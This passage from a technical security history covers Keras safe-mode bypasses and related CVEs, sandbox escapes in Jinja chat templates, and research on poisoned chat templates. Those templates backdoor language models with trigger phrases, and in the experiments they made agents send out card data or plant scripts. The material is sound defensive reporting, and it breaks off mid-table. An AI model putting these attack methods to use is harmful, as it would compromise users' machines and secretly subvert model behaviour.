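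A file with the `.keras` extension doesn't always use the new format. According to TensorFlow's release notes, saving a model as `xyz.keras` produced an HDF5 file until version 2.13 came out in July 2023. In version 2.12, developers had to request the new format explicitly.

### What safe mode promised

The new format came with a loading option, `safe_mode`, which is on by default. It makes Keras stop with an error when it reaches a Lambda layer containing bytecode, before unpacking the bytecode. CERT/CC, JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) and Digregorio and colleagues all date the option to version 2.13, but TensorFlow's release notes show it was already in 2.12.

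The name "safe mode" suggests broader protection than Keras' documentation describes. *Whole model saving & loading* says the option disallows "unsafe lambda deserialization", meaning the restoration of saved lambdas, and applies only to the new format. It also warns that loading a model with safe mode off could run arbitrary code. A reader could easily conclude that safe mode prevents this, although Keras' developers don't promise that there. TensorFlow's announcement encouraged that conclusion by calling the format "safe by default".

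Safe mode works like the consent flags for remote code. According to the error message, users can pass `safe_mode=False` if they trust the model's source, which permits every Lambda function in the file. Authors can still save files that contain lambdas. Keras only warns them that doing so is unsafe and that users will have to turn off safe mode to load the model.

| Format | Where the bytecode is | When `load_model` runs it | Did safe mode check it at the end of 2024? |
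|---|---|---|---|
| HDF5 | JSON configuration inside the file | Load time | No |
| SavedModel with Keras metadata | `keras_metadata.pb` | Load time, in Keras 2 | No |
| `.keras` archive | `config.json` | Load time, if the user has turned safe mode off | Yes |

### CVE-2024-3660

In May 2023, HiddenLayer published a script that adds hostile Lambda layers to HDF5 models. HiddenLayer tested it with version 2.11.0, but the attack would also have worked in 2.12, because safe mode didn't cover HDF5.

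The problem received a CVE number only in April 2024, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), also known as VU#253266. CERT/CC warned that an attacker could add a Lambda layer to a popular model and redistribute it, and listed Keras versions before 2.13 as affected. Tenable's *CVE-2024-3660* (2024) gives a severity score of 9.8, based on the assumption that the attack requires no user action.

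CERT/CC had notified Google in January. Google did not consider this a vulnerability, because TensorFlow's security policy already warned that models are programs. CERT/CC issued the CVE anyway to get people to upgrade. It argued that many newcomers would expect a trusted library to run only its own code and a model only to make predictions. This is a good reason to change the default, because a policy warning doesn't help users who haven't read it.

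CERT/CC also suggested ways for developers to limit embedded code, such as banning Python features like `exec`, allowing only a safe subset of the language, or running the code in a sandbox. Safe mode uses none of these methods and either blocks the function or runs it without restrictions.

### Why upgrading was not enough

CERT/CC acknowledged in its advisory that Keras did not check models in the older formats. The TensorFlow project had promised to support those formats "in perpetuity", so an attacker could save a hostile model as HDF5. Oligo Security called this a *downgrade attack* and confirmed that it worked on the latest version at the time. Oligo described making the file with an old version of Keras, but newer versions could also write HDF5.

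The attack could also affect people who never called Keras themselves. Oligo ran code through Google's TFLite Converter, which prepares models for phones, and through Apache Beam, a data-processing system, because both could load HDF5 models with Keras. Neither program had a CVE for this, so a company checking its software for known flaws could have missed it.

The Keras 3 code reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) shows the cause. `load_model` accepted the `safe_mode` option for any file but didn't pass it to the part of Keras that reads HDF5. Someone who explicitly set `safe_mode=True` for an HDF5 file got neither protection nor a warning. Keras fixed this in version 3.11.3, in 2025.

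Keras 3, released in late 2023, no longer opened SavedModels with `load_model`, so Lambda layers in SavedModels endangered only people still using Keras 2. Refusing lambdas in HDF5 files would have been safer, but it would have stopped harmless old models from loading until users turned safe mode off.

### A layer whose code the user already has

Keras recommends writing anything more complicated than a simple operation as a custom layer class. Kovelamudi and Chollet give the example of a layer that multiplies its input by a number called `factor`. Setting `factor` to 1/255 would scale pixels. The `.keras` file stores the name of the class and the value of `factor`, but none of the Python code.

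Anyone who loads the model must therefore already have the class. They can *register* it, which adds it to a list of classes Keras recognises, or pass it directly to `load_model`. An attacker who alters the file can change `factor` but can't change what the class does with it.

Custom classes have other advantages over Lambda layers. They don't depend on one version of Python's bytecode, and Keras can train any adjustable numbers they contain. If a Lambda function uses such a number from outside the layer, Keras doesn't track it, so it stays unchanged during training.

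The drawback is that the model no longer fits in one file. As with weights-only formats, the user has to get the code separately and decide whether to trust it, but the code is readable Python that they can check first.

Authors can sometimes avoid custom code. Keras has a built-in `Rescaling` layer for the pixel example, so the file needs to store only the number. For a more unusual calculation, the author can export the model as a SavedModel, which doesn't need the class. However, an exported model is meant only for making predictions, and it again exposes the user to TensorFlow's file operators.

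### The view at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, the standard advice was to upgrade Keras, use `.keras` files and leave safe mode on. CERT/CC had recommended all three. The remaining danger seemed to come from old files and old versions of Keras. Digregorio and colleagues found no CVE from before 2025 for either the `.keras` format or safe mode. The only other CVE they found for loading Keras models, from 2021, concerned a YAML format that Keras had since abandoned.

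The lack of CVEs was weak evidence that the format was safe. In February 2024, someone reported to Huntr, a site that pays for reports of software flaws, that Keras could read pickled data from a rarely used type of weights file. The report apparently led to no action at the time, and the Keras team fixed the problem in January 2025 without publishing an advisory.

Many users nevertheless trusted safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues later surveyed people who work with machine learning, and more than 90% of those who had shared models but did not specialise in security were not concerned about arbitrary code execution when safe mode was on. But safe mode blocked only functions stored in the file. `config.json` could still name functions already on the user's computer, and researchers used this to bypass safe mode from 2025 onwards.

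## 2023–2026: Chat templates and tokenizer files

Lambda layers are optional in Keras models, but almost every language model built for conversation comes with a chat template, which is a program. Software that runs the model also runs the template, usually every time the user sends a message.

A language model only continues a sequence of text. To teach it to hold a conversation, developers train it on sample conversations, with markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. Different models, such as Mistral and Zephyr, use different markers. A programmer who uses the wrong ones may never notice, because the model still answers, only worse. Hugging Face introduced chat templates in October 2023 to prevent this mistake.

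Small mistakes can happen even with the right template. Templates often insert a start-of-text marker, and Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, points out that the tokenizer may then add a second one without warning.

### From a list of messages to a prompt

A very simple template has three lines:

```
{% for message in messages %}
From {{ message.role }}: {{ message.content }}
{% endfor %}
```

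Jinja runs the instructions between percent signs, replaces each expression in double braces with its value, and copies everything else unchanged. If the list contains one message, with the role `user` and the content "Is the shop open today?", the output is `From user: Is the shop open today?`. Each further message adds a line.

Real templates use the model's own markers and can run to hundreds of lines, because they also describe tools the model can call or insert placeholders for images. They often add text that the user didn't type. In an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the template ends the prompt with an empty reasoning section, which makes the model answer without reasoning first.

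Models with safetensors weights keep the chat template in `tokenizer_config.json` or a separate file. Many people who run models on their own computers instead use GGUF, a format that puts everything in one file. It comes from llama.cpp, a C++ program for running language models on ordinary hardware. A GGUF file starts with a header and a metadata table, followed by the weights. The metadata includes the template as text under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`.

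*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A model's developer usually publishes only the full-size weights, and volunteers compress them into GGUF files, so the person who packed the template into the file is often a stranger to both the developer and the user. Reading the template on the model's web page may not help. According to *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026), the page can show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

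### How a template can run commands

Jinja is a Python library that web developers use to build pages. They write the templates themselves and take only the data from strangers, whereas a stranger writes the template in a downloaded model.

A Jinja expression can look up an object's attributes, as `message.role` does in the example above. Almost everything in Python is an object, including text, and every object has internal attributes that lead to other parts of the running program. A hostile template can start from an ordinary object, move to its class, and from there reach a list of the classes Python has loaded. One of those classes gives access to the module for running system commands. This attack, called *template injection*, requires only the template.

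Jinja has a restricted mode, the *template sandbox*, for templates from untrusted sources. Transformers uses the stricter of its two versions, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`. By default, the sandbox blocks access to private and internal attributes, so the attack fails at its first step. The stricter version also stops a template from changing the lists and dictionaries it receives.

The sandbox can't protect a program that passes the template something dangerous, such as an object with a method that deletes files. Jinja's developers therefore advise passing only the data the template needs. Transformers passes the conversation, any tool descriptions and a few functions, including one that raises an error and one that gives the current date.

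### CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python

The Python library llama-cpp-python lets programs use llama.cpp. Until May 2024, it rendered templates from GGUF files in ordinary Jinja, without the sandbox. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) traces the attack through the library's code:

1. A program opened a GGUF file, and the library read its metadata.
2. If the programmer hadn't chosen a chat format, the library compared the file's template with the formats it already knew. When it recognised one, it used its own code for that format.
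3. Otherwise, it passed the template to Jinja, which prepared it for use but didn't run it.
4. When the program sent its first chat message, Jinja ran the template, along with any commands hidden in it.

The researcher who reported the flaw demonstrated the attack by using a file editor to replace the template in a small Qwen model. The new template created an empty file on the victim's computer, but it could as easily have given an attacker remote control.

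The flaw affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71. Version 0.2.72 fixed it by rendering templates in the immutable sandbox. OSV scores its severity at 9.6, while MITRE's *CVE-2024-34359* scores it at 9.7 from the same ratings.

Tenable's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) records the nickname "Llama Drama". Elliott repeats an estimate that the flaw affected more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face. The flaw was in the library, so this is not a count of malicious models. Loading a benign model was safe even with an old version of the library, but an attacker could make any GGUF model malicious.

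### Escapes from the sandbox

The sandbox itself has had flaws. Elliott lists two, both involving `format`, a Python method that inserts values into text and can look up their attributes. Jinja's sandbox normally replaces `format` with a safe version.

CVE-2024-56326 let a template save a reference to the original method and pass it to a *filter*, a function that transforms a value. If the filter called the method, the template could escape the sandbox. Jinja has no built-in filter that does this, so the attack worked only in applications that had added one. CVE-2025-27516 was more serious because a template could get the unprotected method through `attr`, a built-in filter. Jinja 3.1.5 fixed the first flaw and 3.1.6 fixed the second.

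Jinja is a separate package from Transformers, so updating Transformers doesn't necessarily update the sandbox.

### The same mistake in SGLang

Two years after Llama Drama, Stuart Beck found almost the same flaw in SGLang, a program for serving language models. CERT/CC published it as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. The flaw was in SGLang's *reranking* feature, which sorts documents by relevance to a query.

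The Hacker News (2026) describes the attack. The attacker puts a malicious template in a GGUF model and includes a phrase that SGLang associates with Qwen3's reranking model. After the victim loads the model, the phrase causes SGLang to use the faulty code when a reranking request arrives. That code renders the template in ordinary Jinja, which runs the attacker's Python code on the server.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8, which is high for one that an attacker can use only after someone at the victim's organisation has loaded the attacker's model. CERT/CC considers servers that accept requests from untrusted networks most at risk, but keeping the server private would not stop the attack, because an employee's ordinary reranking request would also run the template.

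SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC before publication. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated summary from a cloud-security company, reports that they accepted a fix on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11. Wiz found no confirmed attacks. The fix was to use Jinja's immutable sandbox, which llama-cpp-python had adopted in 2024. The mistake is easy to repeat because the sandbox is optional, and every program that renders templates itself has to choose to use it.

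### Templates that use up a server's resources

A template can also harm a server without escaping the sandbox. A few lines of Jinja can repeat a step billions of times or produce an enormous amount of text. The sandbox limits each range to 100,000 numbers, according to Jinja's source code as reproduced in the documentation of the config-ninja package. But a template can put one loop inside another, and two nested loops of 100,000 steps each repeat the inner step 10 billion times.

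Jinja's developers don't try to prevent this in the sandbox, and instead advise people to limit the whole application's processor time and memory. The consequences are milder than with code execution, since an attacker can slow or crash a service this way but can't steal anything from it.

### Jinja without Python

Many programs that run language models aren't written in Python, so their developers have rebuilt the parts of Jinja that chat templates need. For example, Hugging Face's *@huggingface/jinja* is a minimal JavaScript version, and Docs.rs' *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0* documents a Rust package that applies chat templates the same way Transformers does.

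These versions have none of Python's internal attributes for a template to reach. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) notes that the usual injection attacks therefore don't work in C++ programs such as llama.cpp. llama-cpp-python was vulnerable because it rendered the template in Python before passing the prompt to llama.cpp. A rebuilt engine can still have its own bugs, including memory errors if it is written in C++.

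The engines also differ in which parts of Jinja they support. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a set of templates for several Qwen models, mainly fixes errors in the official versions, but it also includes a section on the limits of one engine, minijinja. Fixing errors is a good reason to replace a model's template, so a template that differs from the developer's isn't necessarily hostile.

### Templates that change the model's answers

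An attacker who can't run code through a template can still use it to control the model's input. For example, the template could insert an instruction to recommend a certain product. The model would treat it like an instruction from the company running the service, and the user would see only the answer.

Such a *poisoned template* uses ordinary Jinja features, so the sandbox doesn't stop it. It also avoids filters that check users' messages for hidden instructions, because the template adds its text afterwards. Elliott describes templates that remove text, such as a company's safety instructions. Others could stay inactive until a certain date, using the date function that Transformers supplies, or contain instructions in characters invisible to a person reading the template.

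Replacing a poisoned template with a clean one removes the hidden behaviour completely, because the template is a piece of text. Elliott also warns that safety training can't remove a hidden behaviour like this, citing Anthropic's research on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave on a signal. That comparison is misleading because a sleeper agent's behaviour is in its weights, where nobody can simply read it or cut it out.

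### Experiments with poisoned templates

The security company Pillar Security described the attack in July 2025. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) introduces a larger follow-up study, in which Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu tested 18 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The modified templates behaved exactly like the originals unless the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase. When it did, the template put an extra instruction at the start of the prompt, before any instructions from the company running the model. The change took fewer than ten lines.

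In the first test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions with a clean template and with a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger. With the clean template and no trigger, the models averaged 90% accuracy. The trigger alone or the poisoned template alone made almost no difference, but together they reduced accuracy to 15%. For example, one model said the capital of Australia was Sydney.

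In the second test, the template contained an instruction to include the attacker's web address in answers. Models did so 90% of the time when the instruction was to show the address, 81% when it was to hide the address in a comment, and 67% when it was to encode it. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 80%, which is true only of the first two methods.

Models that are better at following instructions may be more vulnerable. Among the Llama models, accuracy under attack fell steadily as model size increased, from 19% for the smallest to 0.2% for the largest. The pattern isn't universal, since the small Qwen3-4B still answered 68% of questions correctly. The researchers don't claim to have shown a cause.

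The attack is more dangerous when the model controls an *agent*, a program that can take actions such as browsing the web or editing files. The researchers gave a shopping agent a poisoned model whose template reacted to the words "Card Number" and "CVV". In all four trials, the agent sent the test customer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. In another demonstration, a coding agent secretly added the attacker's script to a web application when the developer asked it to "make it production ready". These trials show that the attack can work in real software, but there were too few to show how often it would succeed.

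Larger tests on two standard sets of agent tasks gave more mixed results. On one set, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 69% of triggered cases with one model, 61% with another and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B usually either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, but it did not refuse. Defences against hidden instructions mostly made little difference. One reduced the attack's success with one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

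Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, found a similar weakness in models that sort text into categories. They put an instruction in the template to choose the attacker's category whenever a sentence contained a certain word or phrase, and in some tests this worked every time. They tested six open models and three closed ones. The results for open models matter more here, because a closed model is run by its owner, so users don't download its template.

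Neither team's templates triggered a warning from Hugging Face's checks. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to look for malicious templates, but it caught only a small fraction of them.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face in November 2026

Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), this included reading 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the following day.

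All the templates stayed within Jinja and inserted text meant to get someone or something else to run a command in PowerShell, a command-line program that comes with Windows.

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models and downloads | Two models, 1,946 downloads | Three models, 482 downloads |
| When the template adds text | Every message | Messages containing "What is" |
| What the text tells the model to do | Start every answer with a PowerShell command | Have an agent download a script and run it in a hidden window |
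| Who has to run the command | The user, by pasting it into PowerShell | An agent with access to PowerShell |
| What then runs | A program hidden in the model file | An unknown script |

Mir2k hid the program after the model's weights. Software such as llama.cpp reads only the parts of a GGUF file that the header lists, so it ignored the extra data and the model worked normally. The same method would fail with safetensors, whose loader rejects files with any data beyond the listed weights.

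The hidden program was a *trojan*, which gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), it could steal passwords saved in browsers, record typing and use the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

Loading one of these models did not by itself infect a computer. With the Mir2k models, the victim had to be using Windows and have a version with the altered template. The account uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates only on the 26th. The model also had to print the command as the template instructed, and the user had to paste it into PowerShell. The first altered template worked only if the model was in a particular downloads folder, but Mir2k replaced it the same day with one that searched all the user's files.

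The attack in the timdedid models worked only if the user connected the model to an agent with permission to run PowerShell commands and sent a message containing "What is". The model also had to follow the inserted instruction, and the script had to be available at the attacker's address. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so what it did is unknown.

Düzgün describes the downloads as victims in the report's title, but explains in the text that the number of downloads isn't the number of people. Some people may have downloaded a model several times or never opened it, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the template that triggered it. According to KIberblick, nobody knows how many computers were infected.

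Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the five models are a tiny fraction of the total. The true number could be higher, because such a scan finds only what its author knew to look for. Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker could split up or disguise the suspicious parts of a template.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, KIberblick found a copy of one timdedid model still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Disabling the repositories also did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

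### Other tokenizer files

A tokenizer's settings can also select which code runs. The `tokenizer_class` field in `tokenizer_config.json` names the class that processes the text. If Transformers already includes that class, the field only selects code the user has installed. For a custom class, an `auto_map` entry points to a Python file, which Transformers runs only with the user's consent.

`tokenizer.json` is safer because it can't contain Python code or point to any. It holds the vocabulary, which gives each piece of text a number, and a list of processing steps. The library that reads it, written mainly in Rust, supports a limited set of steps, such as converting text to lower case or splitting it at spaces. The file can set options for these steps but can't define new ones. To run code through the file, an attacker would have to exploit a bug in the library.

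Like a poisoned chat template, an altered tokenizer file can change what the model reads and writes without changing the weights or running commands. If an attacker swaps the numbers for "yes" and "no", the model receives the number it learned for "no" when the user types "yes", and the user sees "no" when the model answers "yes". The file can also specify text replacements, which are a standard processing step, so an attacker could delete the word "not" from every message. These attacks are cruder than a poisoned template because a fixed replacement can't respond to the rest of the conversation.

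### Status in December 2026

Updating to llama-cpp-python 0.2.72, SGLang 0.5.11 and Jinja 3.1.6, or later versions, blocks the known ways for a chat template to run code. Developers of new Python programs for running models could still repeat the mistake of rendering templates without the sandbox. A template can also still exhaust a machine's resources if the operator hasn't set limits.

Poisoned templates still work, and a software update is unlikely to stop them because templates are meant to add text to prompts. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided that it wasn't a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download, but most users don't know that those models include templates, which are programs.

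The most reliable precaution is to compare the template in the downloaded file with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, although it also flags harmless corrections. In llama.cpp, users can use the `--chat-template-file` option to override the file's template with one they have reviewed. A poisoned template can do the most damage through an agent, so it is also sensible to run agents that use unfamiliar models on a machine without real accounts or passwords.

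A custom tokenizer class, like any other code from a model repository, still needs the user's consent to run. A plain `tokenizer.json` isn't designed to run code, but users who need to rely on a model's answers should get that file from the model's developer too.

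## 2025–2026: How Keras safe mode was bypassed

Safe mode makes Keras refuse Lambda layers that contain bytecode, but an attacker doesn't need to supply any. Python includes functions that start programs and run commands, and a model file can name one. Until 2025, Keras imported and used almost any class or function named in `config.json`, as long as it was installed on the user's computer.

### CVE-2025-1550: any function could be a layer

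Digregorio and colleagues made a model whose `config.json` listed `subprocess.run`, Python's standard function for starting another program, as a layer. Keras looked up the name, found an ordinary function and made no further checks. It then connected the layers by calling each one with the inputs listed in the file, and calling `subprocess.run` started the attacker's program. Safe mode was on but didn't prevent this, because the file contained no bytecode to block.

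JFrog and a researcher, Peng Zhou, found the weakness independently. JFrog's attack used a Lambda layer, which can hold the name of an existing function instead of bytecode. Keras always passes such a function an array of numbers as its first argument. This rules out many dangerous functions, because a function that runs commands needs text as its first argument.

JFrog got round this with `nsmallest`, a harmless standard function that finds the smallest items in a list. It works even when its first argument is an array, and it can apply another function to each item before comparing them. JFrog supplied a list containing one shell command and chose Python's function for running shell commands as the function to apply.

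Keras fixed this in version 3.9.0, released on 4 March 2025, by importing classes and functions only from Keras itself and three companion packages, `keras_hub`, `keras_cv` and `keras_nlp`. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) lists every earlier version of Keras 3 as affected and gives a severity score of 9.8, while Google's score is 7.3. GitLab's score is based on the attack needing no action by a user, which is hard to justify because someone has to load the model.

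### CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906: attacks with Keras' own functions

An allowlist that approves whole packages is unsafe if any function in them is dangerous. Keras has functions that download files, change Keras's own settings and load other models, and a Lambda layer could still name them.

JFrog pointed this out eight days after the release of 3.9.0. Its example was `keras.utils.get_file`, which downloads a file from a web address and saves it in a chosen folder. Developers normally use it to fetch training data, but a hostile model could use it to add the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the victim's computer. OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) records this flaw as CVE-2025-8747, with a severity score of 8.8. Keras released versions 3.9.1, 3.9.2 and 3.10.0 after JFrog had published its explanation,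 and all three were still vulnerable.

The second attack, CVE-2025-9906, turned safe mode off from inside the model file. Safe mode is a setting in the running program, and Keras has a function, `enable_unsafe_deserialization`, that lets users turn it off. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) explains that an early entry in the file's `config.json` could call this function, so that safe mode no longer blocked the hostile bytecode in a Lambda layer later in the same file.

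Digregorio and colleagues, who reported this flaw, used a lower-level function to change the same setting. Their demonstration then called Keras' model loader with safe mode disabled. They stress that an attacker could build other routes from different internal functions. INCIBE gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6.

Version 3.11.0 fixed both flaws with a stricter check. Besides coming from a trusted package, an object that Keras fetches from an imported module must now be a `KerasSaveable`, the parent type of layers, optimizers and other things that belong in a saved model. A download function doesn't have that type, so a model file can no longer call it just because it is part of Keras.

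The maintainers also blocked several internal functions by name, including those used in the demonstrations. The type check is more valuable because it also excludes functions that nobody has yet thought of abusing.

JFrog had also suggested an option to refuse every Lambda layer, including those that only name a function. Another suggestion was to let users list the functions that a Lambda layer could call. A short list would be very strict, but someone opening a stranger's model would rarely know which functions it legitimately needed.

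### CVE-2025-9905 and the argument over HDF5

The next bypass took no ingenuity, because Keras ignored safe mode when it opened an old HDF5 file.

The person who reported this acknowledged that Keras' documentation limited safe mode to the newer format, but objected that Keras gave no warning, according to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv*. The reporter had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they expected the option to do with an HDF5 file. None expected Keras to ignore the option, even after reading the documentation. This was a small, informal sample, but if specialists misread the option, other users probably did too.

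Digregorio and colleagues first reported the flaw to Google's open-source security team, which marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that developers promise to defend, so any way through it counts as a flaw. The team had changed its mind after the attack that switched safe mode off, and now considered the option too unreliable to depend on. It conceded that "safe mode" might be a poor name.

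Google's team argued that a truly safe mode wasn't really possible in Python, because "models are code" and loading an untrusted one is like running an untrusted program. TensorFlow's security policy takes the same position on SavedModels.

But Google's team said that it didn't speak for the Keras maintainers, who might disagree. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-123* (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.3.

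The maintainers applied safe mode's rules, including the restrictions added in 3.11.0, to HDF5 files. The reporter had suggested that Keras instead stop with an error whenever someone opened an HDF5 file with safe mode on. The maintainers' solution was better because safe mode is on by default, so the error would have appeared for every HDF5 model, and users would have learned to turn safe mode off to open harmless files.

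Fixing such flaws is worthwhile even if safe mode remains imperfect, because many people will load models without a sandbox whatever Google advises, and each fix removes an attack that would have worked on them. Google's concern is also reasonable, because each fix may encourage people to rely on an option that has failed repeatedly. Keras can address both concerns by continuing to repair safe mode while telling users plainly not to depend on it.

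### Permitted layers with dangerous settings

The type check in 3.11.0 stopped model files from naming arbitrary functions, but some of Keras's own layers can do dangerous things if an attacker chooses their settings.

`TorchModuleWrapper` lets a Keras model include a component written in PyTorch. Its entry in `config.json` contained the component as pickled data, which Keras passed to PyTorch's loader with the protective `weights_only` option turned off. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) shows that this allowed code execution even with safe mode on. The victim needed PyTorch installed, but Keras could be running on a different backend, such as JAX in one of HiddenLayer's examples.

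This flaw, CVE-2025-49655, affected versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, so the release that closed the two previous bypasses also introduced this one. HiddenLayer reported it on 30 July 2025. Keras published a fix two weeks later and included it in version 3.11.3. HiddenLayer scores its severity at 9.8, again assuming that an attack requires no user action.

`TFSMLayer` has a similar problem with SavedModels. It lets a Keras model use a SavedModel as a layer, and `config.json` gives the path to the SavedModel's folder. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), Keras 3.13.0 loaded whatever was at that path even in safe mode, and the attacker's graph ran when the victim used the model. The attacker also had to get the SavedModel onto the victim's machine, perhaps by publishing both models in one folder. When the graph ran, it could use TensorFlow's file operators.

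The bounty site huntr rated this flaw high severity and paid $900 for the report. The fix applied safe mode to `TFSMLayer`. According to NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, a copy of the release notes, Keras now stops with an error unless the user has turned safe mode off. The maintainers made the same change in version 3.12.1 for people who had stayed on the 3.12 series.

A third layer, `StringLookup`, converts words to numbers using a vocabulary list, which a developer can supply directly or as a path to a file. In CVE-2025-12058, a model file contained the path to a private file on the victim's computer, and Keras read that file's contents into the layer as vocabulary. The path could also be a web address, so loading a hostile model on a company's server could make the server send requests to internal systems that the attacker couldn't reach directly. This is called *server-side request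 forgery*.

OSV's *Keras is vulnerable to arbitrary local file loading and Server-Side Request Forgery* (2026) rates this flaw at only 5.9. The attacker still needs a way to get the file's contents back, as with ONNX's external data. Keras fixed the flaw in version 3.12.0. According to Keras' *Releases*, that version also began storing the whole vocabulary in the archive when saving these layers, instead of only the path to a vocabulary file. This removes the main legitimate reason for a saved model to point to a vocabulary file elsewhere.

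### Weights files that point to other files

A `.keras` archive stores its weights in HDF5, a format that can spread large datasets over several files. One way it does this is *external storage*, which lets an HDF5 file store an array's bytes in another file. Keras followed these references without restricting which files they named, so a model could load a private file as weights. Someone with access to the model's predictions or a re-saved copy could then recover the file's contents.

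GitLab records this as CVE-2026-1669 and notes that safe mode had no effect on it. Safe mode governs how Keras builds objects from `config.json`, but this attack was in the weights file. The flaw affected versions from 3.0.0, and Keras 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 fixed it.

The first fix didn't block *virtual datasets*, which combine parts of other HDF5 files into one array. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* describes how an attacker could use them in version 3.13.2 to read other HDF5 files on the victim's computer. This attack was narrower because login keys and passwords aren't normally stored in HDF5, though other people's model weights or research data might be. Version 3.12.2 blocked virtual datasets and, according to NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2*, extended the checks to old `.h5` models.

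Even then, a third case remained in versions up to 3.14.0, according to GitLab's list. Two other parts of Keras, `load_weights` and `KerasFileEditor`, skipped the functions that reject links to outside files. `load_weights` loads weights into an existing model. `KerasFileEditor` is a tool for examining and editing saved models, so a cautious user might well open a suspicious file with it before loading the model.

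The declared size of arrays led to a similar series of incomplete fixes. An HDF5 file smaller than 400 kilobytes can declare an array of 50 million by 50 million numbers while storing only a few bytes of data. At four bytes per number, the array would fill about 10 petabytes of memory, so the program crashes. Keras first added a check to `KerasFileEditor`. Debian's *CVE-2026-12570* notes that the same attack still worked in `load_model`, the function most people use. Version 3.15.0 fixed that. These flaws only let an attacker crash a program, so they matter mostly to services that open uploaded models automatically.

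Keras also had path traversal flaws in its functions for unpacking archives. Before version 3.14.0, it checked that each file would end up inside the program's current working directory, rather than the folder it was unpacking into. If the program had started in the top-level folder of the disk, as many programs in containers do, every path passed the check and an attacker could write files outside the intended folder. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2324* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 8.1, but the victim's program has to use these functions to unpack an archive from the attacker. Opening an ordinary `.keras` file with `load_model` doesn't do that.

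### CVE-2026-12481: an unset option

In July 2026, a new CVE showed that safe mode could still fail to block bytecode, which was its original purpose. The cause was one line of code that treated an unset option as if it had been turned off.

Inside Keras, safe mode can be true, false or `None`, Python's value for something unset. `load_model` sets it to true by default. A program can also build a single layer from its configuration without calling `load_model`, and in that case safe mode may be unset. The Lambda layer's check worked as follows:

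1. Keras looked for a value passed directly to the layer and found `None`.
2. It looked for a setting in the surrounding program, and again found `None`.
3. It raised an error only if the result was true. Python treats `None` like false in such a test, so no error occurred.
4. It unpacked the bytecode and turned it into a working function.

Corgea shows the corrected code from version 3.15.0, which blocks the bytecode unless safe mode is explicitly set to false. If a programmer forgets to set the option, the layer now stays blocked.

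The sources differ on which versions had the flaw. MITRE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026) lists only 3.14.0, and Corgea also found the faulty line in 3.14.1. OSV's *Keras* (2026) lists almost every version, with fixes in 3.12.3 and 3.15.0. That range is too broad, because it includes versions from long before safe mode existed. But the fix in 3.12.3 suggests that the flaw extended beyond the 3.14 series, so anyone on 3.12 or 3.13 should update too.

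OSV's severity score of 8.8 is reasonable for a service that accepts layer configurations from strangers and builds the layers itself, but too high for someone who only uses `load_model`. The advisories also mention `clone_model`, which copies a model already in memory. Attackers are less likely to use it, because they would first have to get a model with a malicious Lambda layer loaded.

Later that month, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) reported a similar flaw in a different layer. In version 3.15.0, `TorchModuleWrapper` still unpickled data when safe mode was unset. The maintainers had fixed the Lambda layer in that release, but each layer had its own check. INCIBE gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8.

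The table covers the main flaws and the versions that fixed them.

| Flaw | What the attacker used | What it allowed | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Any Python function, named as a layer | Code execution | 3.9.0 | 7.3 (Google), 9.8 (GitLab) |
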